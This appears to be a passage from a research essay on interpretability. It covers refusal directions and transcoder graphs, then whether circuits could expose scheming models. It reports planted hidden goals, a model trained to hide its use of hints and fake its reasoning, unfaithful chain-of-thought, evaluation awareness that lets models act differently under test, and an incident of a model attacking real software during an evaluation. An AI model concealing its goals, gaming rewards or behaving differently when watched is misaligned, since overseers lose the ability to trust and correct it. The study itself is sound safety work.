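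A second experiment supports the direction's role more clearly in Phi-4-mini than in Llama. Guidance written with clinicians made both models refuse less and lowered their refusal coordinates. Goel and colleagues then lowered the coordinate by the same amount without the guidance. On Reddit posts, this cut Phi-4-mini's refusals from 35.3 to 15.2 per cent. Raising the coordinate with the guidance in place increased refusals from 1.7 to 10.5 per cent. In Llama, raising the coordinate restored no refusals. Lowering it cut explicit refusals from 18.6 to 6.2 per cent, but an equally large shift in a random direction cut them almost as much, to 7.7 per cent.

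The transcoder graphs come from three smaller models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They cover 20 responses that didn't adequately address the person's distress, which is a different problem from refusing. In Gemma's graphs, hedging features appear alongside features for danger and distress. Llama's graphs contain features for apologies and internet-forum style, and Qwen's contain features for a supportive template, with only weak links to suicide risk.

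Qwen2.5-1.5B had no transcoders of its own, so the researchers used Qwen3-1.7B to explain its responses. The Qwen graphs therefore describe a replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B, which didn't write the responses. Qwen3-1.7B's top prediction matched the word being explained in only 38 of 70 cases.

We can't tell whether the two methods agree, because they were applied to different models and different behaviours. The graphs are compatible with the direction results, but many other graphs would be too. Goel and colleagues say that the graphs don't explain the refusal experiments. They propose comparing graphs for matched responses, some that refuse and some that engage, then intervening on the concepts that differ.

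### "The model refuses because it recognised harm"

This explanation combines claims about a state, a computation and a path, and the evidence for each is different.

The state claim is that some of the model's activations represent the request as harmful. In the six open models that Goel and colleagues examined, the direction distinguished new harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, and interventions along it affected refusal. But models usually refuse harmful requests, so the direction could represent a decision to refuse instead of a judgment about harm. Disclosures of suicidal thoughts partly distinguish these explanations, because they aren't requests for harmful help, yet the direction predicts which of them a model will refuse. Either the models wrongly represent some disclosures as harmful requests, or the direction is closer to a decision to refuse. The features in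 Haiku's bomb graph have the same ambiguity, since Lindsey and colleagues put harmful requests and refusals in one group.

The computation claim is that the model works out the harm from the content, for example by combining its representations of bleach and ammonia. This claim has the weakest support. Removing features shows that they matter, but not that Haiku's MLPs combine them as the transcoder does. The "make a bomb" experiment inserted the result of the inference, so it didn't test how Haiku reaches that result. The 699 edges in Qwen show which components contribute to the coordinate, but not what any of them computes.

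The evidence is strongest for the last part of the path, from a harm or refusal state to the refusal itself, because interventions in several original models change whether they refuse. The path to that state is less clear, since it may depend on attention. A graph for the first token of a reply can also miss much of the path in a model that reasons before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the written reasoning in four such models influences whether they refuse. Holding the reasoning constant made the outcome vary much less.

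### An interchange test with matched requests

Nobody seems to have tested the whole explanation by swapping transcoder features between harmful and harmless requests. *Refusal mechanisms* reports a similar early experiment on Llama 2 that didn't use a transcoder. Patching the residual stream at one token and layer made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. The reply still mentioned the pie, so the patch could trigger a refusal without erasing the topic. The reply also described the pie as harmful, but that may be how Llama 2 phrases refusals.

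For the interchange test, the base prompts should be harmless requests that the model answers. Swapping features into them can then only make the model more cautious, so the test doesn't need to elicit harmful text. The source prompts should be closely matched, such as "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I detect a bomb?". In Haiku, harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks between the request and the reply. Swapping features there would avoid having to match words across prompts of different lengths.

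Sources that are harmless but still lead to a refusal, like the spelled-out question about detecting a bomb, are especially useful. They help to separate three things that the swapped features might carry:

| What the features carry | Source: harmful, model refuses | Source: harmless, model refuses | Source: harmless, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognised harm | refuses the base request | answers | answers |
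| a decision to refuse | refuses the base request | refuses | answers |
| only the topic | answers | answers | answers |

The middle column is informative only if the model classifies the harmless source as harmless. Researchers could ask the model whether each request is harmful and keep only those it classifies correctly. They could also insert the same features while the model classifies a harmless request. Features for recognised harm should change the verdict to "harmful", while features for a decision to refuse might produce a refusal but shouldn't change the verdict. Since the claim is about harm in general, researchers should choose the features using some kinds of harm, such as weapons, and test them on others, such as fraud.

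To test the path, researchers would run each swap in both the hybrid and the original, letting attention change in response. The refusal coordinate is a useful common measure because finding it doesn't require a transcoder. Suppose we swap a group of per-layer transcoder features and measure the change in the coordinate at the same token in a later layer. As in the state-capital test, we subtract the features' direct effect, which is what they write along $v$, to leave the effect of the layers in between. If that effect is similar in both models, the hybrid probably represents accurately how those layers turn the features into a refusal signal. Researchers could then repeat the swap in the original while holding $r$ at its base value. If the model still refuses, the features must also affect refusal by another route.

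To test the computation, researchers need a different swap, in which neither prompt leads to a refusal. The base prompt could ask for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and water, and the source prompt for one about cleaning with water and ammonia. Researchers would replace the early features for "water" in the base with those for "ammonia" from the source. If the model infers danger from the combination of bleach and ammonia, it should now refuse. As a control, they could insert features for "soap" instead, which should not cause a refusal. If only the ammonia swap caused a refusal, that would be strong evidence that the original model works out the danger, because neither prompt contained a refusal signal to copy.

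## Could replacement circuits show that a model is scheming?

Replacement circuits could in principle show that a model is scheming, but no published circuit establishes scheming that researchers hadn't trained into the model. In the closest study, researchers traced the effects of a goal that others had trained into the model, but didn't test whether the model acts differently when it thinks someone is watching. Other transcoder work on "deception" covers simpler behaviour, such as keeping a secret on request.

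### What counts as scheming?

A model schemes if it covertly pursues a goal while appearing to comply with what its developers or users want. Making a false statement isn't enough to count as scheming. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, but it doesn't choose concealment for its effect on anyone.

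Language models also choose words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. When the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one in five answers was false. This happened even when the model gave the true answer the higher probability.

Deceit in a role-play doesn't show that a model is scheming either. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 played a stock trader who acts on an insider tip and then hides it from a manager. The prompt supplied the role, the tip and the pressure to perform, so the result shows that GPT-4 can act out a deceitful trader, not that it has a goal of its own. In an exploratory test, Shkolnikov told the two open models that the trader's objective was to maximise returns. This made them favour concealment more, even when it would forfeit the gains, so they weren't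 simply pursuing the stated objective.

A model can also break rules knowingly without scheming, if it does so in pursuit of the user's goal. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user's benefit, and readings of its internal state indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

### What would have to be true inside the model?

A mechanistic claim of scheming has three parts, and each needs its own intervention:

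| Claim | Intervention | Result if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Some state represents the goal | suppress or swap that state in many unrelated tasks | the model's choices shift away from the goal, or towards the new one, in all of them |
| Some state represents being observed or trained | swap that state between prompts that differ only in whether anyone is watching | the model's judgement about being watched changes, but its understanding of the task doesn't |
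| Both states lead to the behaviour | set the two states separately and together | the covert act becomes likely only when the goal is present and the sense of being watched is absent |

The last test matters most, because many models might behave better under observation for other reasons. Let $p(g,o)$ be the probability of the covert act when we set the goal state to present ($g=1$) or absent ($g=0$), and the observation state likewise. The quantity to measure is

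$$\Delta = \big[p(1,0) - p(1,1)\big] - \big[p(0,0) - p(0,1)\big]$$

Suppose a model with the goal commits the act 40 per cent of the time when unobserved and 5 per cent when observed, and that without the goal these rates are 3 and 2 per cent. Then $\Delta$ is 34 percentage points, as we would expect from a schemer. If the four rates were 20, 10, 18 and 8 per cent, $\Delta$ would be zero, because observation would lower the rate by 10 percentage points with or without the goal.

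As in the refusal test, researchers would run these swaps in both the hybrid and the original, with attention free to respond.

Some evidence supports individual parts of the claim that a model is scheming. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increases covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduces such behaviour. This is evidence that awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour, but it doesn't identify a goal.

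Shkolnikov found a related effect by changing whether the trader's manager already knew about the tip. When the manager didn't know, and a report could therefore mislead them, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on wording. With positively framed questions it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but with negatively framed ones it was only 8 and 1.

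### A model with a planted goal

The best evidence from a replacement model comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a model that Marks and colleagues had given a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on fictional documents that described biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It began to act on the other biases too, which suggests a general goal rather than separate habits.

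Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features on this model. They used only pretraining text, which included the fictional documents but no chats. One feature fired almost exclusively on text about the biases. Yet it also fired on all 100 short messages that they put into chat format. Without the chat format, it fired on only one of them, a request for a poem, and one of the biases concerns poetry. Five related features fired on 19 to 100 per cent of the chats and on at most 3 per cent of the plain messages.

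Suppressing these features changed what the model did:

- After a poem, the probability of adding a rhyme about the poem itself fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. Nobody had trained the model to do this.
- After a list of law schools, 42 per cent of 50 sampled replies told the user to call the emergency services if they saw a crime, and 56 per cent encouraged voting. These figures fell to 6 and 0 per cent.
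- Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model switched from "chocolate" to "vegetables".

In the soup example's graph, the path from the bias features to "chocolate" was weaker than the paths from ordinary recipe features. Lindsey and colleagues think that training had also given the model a habit of suggesting chocolate directly, without going through the bias features. A model can therefore act in line with a goal mostly out of habit, and researchers who see only the behaviour could overestimate the goal's role.

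This is good evidence that the model represents a goal and that this representation affects its behaviour, since the same features influenced three unrelated tasks in the original model. It doesn't establish the rest of a scheming claim. The model kept its motive secret because training had punished it for mentioning the biases, and the case study doesn't test any state that represents being observed.

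It was also a favourable case for a transcoder. The fictional documents described the goal at length, so the CLT had plenty of text from which to learn a feature for it, and the feature was easy to label. A goal that emerged by accident during training might not be described in any training documents.

### Keeping a secret on request

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used per-layer transcoders on Qwen3-4B. Their prompts gave the model a random-looking word, told it the word had to stay hidden, and then asked for the word. They counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word.

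They followed graph edges from words like "private" and "hidden", and kept a feature if steering it flipped the model's response. This gave them 112 "deception features". They then steered the ten most common ones on 100 prompts, setting each to six times or minus four times its normal activation. The negative setting made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. The positive setting made the model withhold the word in 21 per cent of the cases where it had revealed it. But the positive setting also made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had withheld it, the opposite of what a deception feature should do.

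Negatively steering two features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", made the model reveal every secret. Steering other pairs from the top ten made it reveal 45.8 per cent on average. The two features therefore have more effect than others on the list, but every feature was listed because steering it had already flipped a reply. A better control would be to steer features unrelated to secrecy with equal strength. The scoring is also flawed, because it would count a garbled reply as deceptive.

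Even with better controls, the study would be about obedience. The model hides the word because the prompt tells it to, so what it appears to do doesn't conflict with what it is trying to do.

### Hidden use of hints

*Believe it or Not* (Singhal and Kumar, ICML 2026) comes closer to covert behaviour. The study used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit answer hints in multiple-choice questions without disclosing them. The trained model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without. It never mentioned the hints and instead wrote plausible but invented reasoning.

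They then looked for the change with CLTs that had been trained on the original Gemma, before this fine-tuning. To see what this can reveal, take a single layer. Let $g$ be the original MLP, $g'$ the fine-tuned one, $\hat g$ the transcoder trained on $g$, and $x'$ the input that the layer receives in the fine-tuned model. The transcoder's error is

$$g'(x') - \hat g(x') = \big[g'(x') - g(x')\big] + \big[g(x') - \hat g(x')\big]$$

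The first bracket is what fine-tuning changed in this MLP. The second is the transcoder's error in imitating the original MLP, and this error may have grown because changes in earlier layers made the input unfamiliar. A rise in the total error therefore shows that something has changed in or before this layer. Singhal and Kumar found, without training a new CLT, that the change was concentrated in layers 20 to 23.

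The method can't describe the new mechanism, because whatever the old features fail to capture ends up in the error. It may also give the wrong location, since an unchanged MLP can show a large error if its input has changed enough. Researchers who have both models can check this without a transcoder by running the original MLP on $x'$ and comparing its output with the fine-tuned MLP's. The method can also miss a change if the new behaviour combines old features in a new way.

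It also doesn't separate the hidden use of hints from everything else that training changed. Singhal and Kumar report that the part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change, and that the CLTs couldn't distinguish it from harmless changes in format. This undermines their conclusion that the mechanism conceals hints regardless of content. They take as proof that the pattern of errors was nearly the same for correct and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971, but a large change in format shared by both conditions would produce a high correlation by itself. If the parts that differ between conditions were independent and a tenth as large as the shared part, the correlation would be about 0.99.

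They also found two features, which they call candidates for the hiding circuit, that fired on every tested prompt but never in the original model. To confirm that these features are part of the circuit, researchers would need to show that they do not fire when there is no hint, and that suppressing them changes whether the model uses or mentions a hint.

A new substitute can describe a new mechanism better than an old one can. Lindsey and colleagues trained their CLT on the model with the planted goal, and Hu and colleagues built adapters that imitate only the difference that training made. Reusing an old substitute may be fine when the two models are similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on one snapshot of the model had stable reconstruction error and sparsity on others. But these measures are averages, so they can miss a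 rare new behaviour.

### Misleading behaviour that nobody trained in

Models also omit hints from their reasoning without being trained to hide them. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. Such omissions aren't necessarily concealment. These tests typically count reasoning as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it omits the hint.

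A graph can sometimes show that a model reached its answer differently from how it said it did. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this figure came from dividing the user's answer by 5, and suppressing the features involved moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. Haiku's written steps therefore misrepresented how it had reached the number, and nobody had deliberately trained it to do that. But this falls well short of scheming, because the graph contains no goal beyond agreeing with the user and nothing about being observed. The graph also can't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer.

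In another case, an attribution graph made deception look less likely. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a tool that returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and Opus reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a lie. They built the graph from crosscoders, which are similar to transcoders but have features that span several layers. It showed that Opus had already worked out 491 while reading the question and had attended to that result instead of the tool's.

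The deception features did fire, but on the words after the false report, perhaps because Opus detected the discrepancy once it was written. A feature labelled "deception" can therefore be active because a model has detected a falsehood, even if the feature didn't cause it. The benign explanation would be more secure if replacing the stored "ends in 91" with "ends in 93" made Opus output 493.

### Why is scheming harder to trace than refusal?

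Researchers can make a model refuse on demand, but scheming may be very rare. If the relevant state appeared on one token in ten million, a transcoder's training set of a billion tokens would contain it about 100 times, and failing to learn it would hardly affect the loss. The planted goal is a partial exception because its features were active in every chat, and a goal that a model always represents would be easier to find than a plan it rarely forms.

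Scheming can also stretch over thousands of tokens, while an attribution graph explains only one. In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, Opus 4.6 told a customer that it would refund $3.50. In its reasoning, it then considered skipping the refund, decided to send it because that would save time, and reconsidered. A graph for any one token would cover only one step of that deliberation. The prompt also told Opus to do what it takes to maximise profits, so the goal wasn't clearly its own.

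Matched prompts are harder to write for scheming than for refusal, where researchers can change "make" to "detect" in a prompt. To study scheming, they need two prompts that differ only in whether the model believes it is being watched, and a sentence such as "nobody will read this" may itself make the model suspect a test.

Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, the model was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Apollo Research, which also tests models for scheming, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment.

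More recently, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for the same awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the internal readings linked a belief about being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this belief changes the model's behaviour. A graph made from a test transcript may therefore explain how a model behaves when it suspects a test, which is when a scheming model would comply.

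A model's statements about being tested aren't a reliable guide to the observation state either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI evaluation. In reruns, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Researchers who sorted transcripts by the model's stated belief could therefore mislabel them as "observed" or "unobserved".

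### Is it reassuring to find no scheming feature?

Only slightly, with current methods. Let $s$ be the probability that a model schemes before anyone looks, and $d$ the probability that a search would find the scheming if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{s(1-d)}{s(1-d) + (1-s)}$$

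Suppose $s$ is 10 per cent. A search that catches 90 per cent of schemers would lower $s$ to about 1 per cent, but one that catches 20 per cent would lower it only to about 8 per cent.

$d$ can easily be low, because several things have to go right. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the transcoder has learned the feature, a 50 per cent chance that it fires on the tested prompts and an 80 per cent chance that someone recognises it, then $d$ is 20 per cent. The relevant state could also be in the error terms. A CLT could also skip that state, for instance by linking the file name "grader.py" directly to cautious behaviour, with no feature for "this is a test" in between.

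Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that failing to find problems would provide only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Barez and colleagues warn that safety training and adversarial testing aren't robust to a model that only pretends to be aligned, but they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to make up for this weakness.

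Developers rely partly on not having found signs of misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. One uses the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and the other three draw on earlier models and on how training works. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

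Failing to find a scheming circuit would be stronger evidence if researchers measured $d$. They could plant different hidden goals in copies of a model, add some copies with no planted goal, and ask a team that doesn't know which is which to search them with the same transcoders and prompts. If the team found 18 of 20 planted goals, finding none in the real model would be much better evidence that it has none. The planted goals should include some that no training document describes, since a transcoder is most likely to miss those.
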